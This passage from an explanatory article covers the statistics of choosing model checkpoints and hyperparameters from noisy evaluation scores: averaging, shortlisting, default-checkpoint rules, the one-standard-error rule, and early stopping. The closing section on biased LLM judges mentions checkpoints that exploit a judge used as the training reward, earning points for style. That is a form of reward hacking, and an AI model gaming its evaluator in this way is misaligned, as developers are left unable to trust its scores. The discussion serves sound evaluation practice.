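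These were decisions about training data. For choosing a checkpoint, averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints helps only if quality changes slowly during training. Suppose the 20 checkpoints form four groups of five neighbours, and all five in a group are equally good. With 200 prompts and independent noise, averaging within groups raises the reliability from about 10% to 35%. The group with the highest average score is then about 0.6 points better than average, while the checkpoint with the highest single score is about 0.45 points better. If quality instead varies independently from one checkpoint to the next, averaging shrinks the real differences as much as the noise, so reliability doesn't improve. Averaging also can't remove errors that neighbours share because they answer the same prompts.

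Averaging weights, as the developers of A.X K2 did, creates a new model, which the developer has to test separately because its score may differ from the average of the six checkpoints' scores. Averaging weights relies on the checkpoints being similar enough for a model between them to work well, which is more plausible for neighbours from one run than for models from separate runs. Including checkpoints that are much worse than the others may lower the new model's quality. If the developer tries averaging different numbers of checkpoints and keeps the best result, they are again selecting by a noisy score.

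Heineman and colleagues also reduced noise by replacing accuracy with a measure of how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer. This raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% in a test where the small models were somewhat larger. Their decision accuracy uses the same measure to rank both the small and the large models, so the gain doesn't show that the new measure is better at predicting the large models' accuracy. A smoother score can still favor the wrong model, as validation loss did in Chang and colleagues' runs.

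### How many candidates to test

Testing fewer candidates leaves more prompts for each. The table divides 4,000 grades equally among different numbers of candidates, which the developer picks without looking at any scores, and gives the winner's real lead over the average candidate:

| Candidates | Prompts each | True quality varies by 1 point | True quality varies by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
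| 4 | 1,000 | 0.61 points | 2.8 points |
| 8 | 500 | 0.65 points | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 200 | 0.58 points | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 100 | 0.49 points | 3.7 points |

If the candidates are similar, testing 4 of them thoroughly is slightly better than testing 20 briefly. If they differ more, cutting the list from 20 to 4 loses more than a point. *Hyperband* likewise recommends trying few hyperparameter settings when random settings perform about equally well. In both cases, the two-stage plan does better than every plan in the table, with leads of 0.75 and 4.4 points, because it tests all 20 candidates before shortening the list.

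The developer has to choose the short list before seeing the scores, for example by taking the last checkpoint of each run. A developer who looks at all 20 scores and then decides that only four checkpoints count is still choosing among 20.

### Keeping the last checkpoint unless another is clearly better

Because the last checkpoint is hard to beat, a developer can keep it by default and switch only if another has a large enough lead. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025), which discusses a similar choice between a default method and an alternative, notes that no threshold is correct on principle. It mentions two conventional thresholds for the lead, one standard error and about 1.6 standard errors. The second corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

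Both conventions are meant for comparing the last checkpoint with a single rival. With 19 equally good rivals and independent noise, the highest-scoring rival will lead the last checkpoint by more than one standard error of the difference about 65% of the time, and by more than 1.6 standard errors about 35% of the time. A developer with 200 prompts per checkpoint would have to require a lead of about 12 points to keep the chance of a needless switch below 5%, and almost no real improvement would pass that threshold.

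Defaulting to the last checkpoint works better in a final round. The developer can include that checkpoint whatever its first-round score, then compare it with three rivals on 500 fresh prompts. A rival then needs a lead of 4.4 points, or 1.6 standard errors, to replace it. If the checkpoints really differ, this rule can still exclude a better one, because the developer will usually reject a rival that is truly 2 points better.

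### The one-standard-error rule

Statisticians often favor simpler models in a similar way. The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. Its inventors used it to choose the size of decision trees.

*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) finds that the rule is often better at identifying which variables matter but worse at prediction. On two real datasets, the setting with the lowest estimated error predicted better than the rule's choice in 52% to 59% of random splits. The usual formula for the standard error also sometimes gave half or twice the correct value. These results come from linear models, but they suggest that a developer who cares only about performance shouldn't expect the rule to help.

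Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, recommend a modified version of the rule to limit overfitting. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) points out that the original rule does not account for the models sharing data. In that paper's nuclear physics problem, the original rule chose models that were much too simple, and the modified rule came close to the truth. Accounting for shared data can make a large difference for checkpoints. With 200 prompts, one checkpoint's score has a standard error of 3.1 points, but if two neighbours share 90% of their noise variance, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.4 points.

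Checkpoints from one run all have the same number of weights, so none is simpler than the others in the usual sense. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) offers a version that doesn't need an order of simplicity. For pass rates, this means subtracting one standard error from each score and picking the highest result. If every checkpoint has the same standard error, the subtraction never changes the winner. It also fails in the earlier example of unequal testing, where shrinkage works. It lowers the best score from 86.6% to about 80.5% in the group with 50 prompts each, and from 77.6% to 76.6% in the group with 2,000, so the checkpoint tested on only 50 prompts still wins.

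### Stopping a search early

A hyperparameter search can stop when the expected gain from trying more settings is smaller than the noise in the scores. Schneider and colleagues tested such a rule on Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting. Some searches showed overtuning, which means they ended with a setting that was worse than an earlier leader. Among those searches, the rule reduced the relative loss by about a quarter. Schneider and colleagues call this effect comparatively small and warn that stopping too soon can miss better settings. The rule also relies on an estimate of the noise in cross-validation, and there is no unbiased way to estimate it.

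Before adding candidates, a developer can compare the expected gain with that from other uses of the same money. After testing 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts each, the developer could use another 4,000 grades to test 20 new checkpoints or to test each old one on 200 more prompts. If true quality varies by 1 point, the new checkpoints add 0.09 points to the winner's real lead, while the extra prompts add 0.20. If it varies by 3 points, either choice adds about 0.6. Training new checkpoints also costs more than testing old ones.

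Schneider and colleagues describe another method that keeps searching but chooses a setting somewhat below the top score. How far below depends on how noisy the scores seem. The method worked well when noise was high but was too cautious when noise was low.

### When the judge is biased

The earlier checkpoint with a true pass rate of 70%, whose style earned it 8 extra points from the judge, won about 21% of the time when every checkpoint had 200 prompts. With the two-stage plan and the same judge, it wins about 26% of the time, and the winner's expected true pass rate is 74.3%, slightly below the 74.5% from equal testing. Picking four of the 20 checkpoints at random and testing each on 1,000 prompts lowers its chance of winning to about 16%, mainly because it usually isn't among the four.

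Averaging scores, racing and predicting missing grades don't remove the judge's bias, and the developer usually can't estimate that bias from the judge's verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that most corrections estimated this way reflect the assumptions built into them. However, the developer can measure a judge's preference for answers in a particular position by swapping the order of the answers.

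Keeping the last checkpoint prevents the developer from picking the one the judge scores highest, but if the same judge supplied the reward during training, the last checkpoint may be the one that exploits it most, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge. Stopping a search when gains become small doesn't reliably help either, because a growing bias looks like continued progress.

The one-standard-error rule offers some protection when the candidates differ in the strength of the KL penalty. The developer can treat the model closest to the starting model as the simplest. In the earlier example, the judge's score kept rising by 2 points with each step away from the starting model. If the standard error of a difference is 3 points, the rule picks the third step instead of the fourth, for a real gain of 1.5 points instead of zero. With ten times as many prompts, the standard error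 falls to about 1 point and the rule picks the fourth step. A fixed limit on the distance from the starting model would keep protecting the developer as the test grew, but it would also rule out any real improvement beyond the limit.

The two-stage plan protects much better against a biased checkpoint if the developer changes the evaluator between rounds. The LLM judge can screen all 20 checkpoints, and people can then rate the four finalists on 100 prompts each, or 400 ratings in total. If the raters don't share the judge's bias, the biased checkpoint's chance of winning falls to about 2%. But with only 100 ratings per finalist, the final round separates the good checkpoints less accurately. When no checkpoint is biased, the winner's expected lead therefore falls from 0.75 points to about 0.5.
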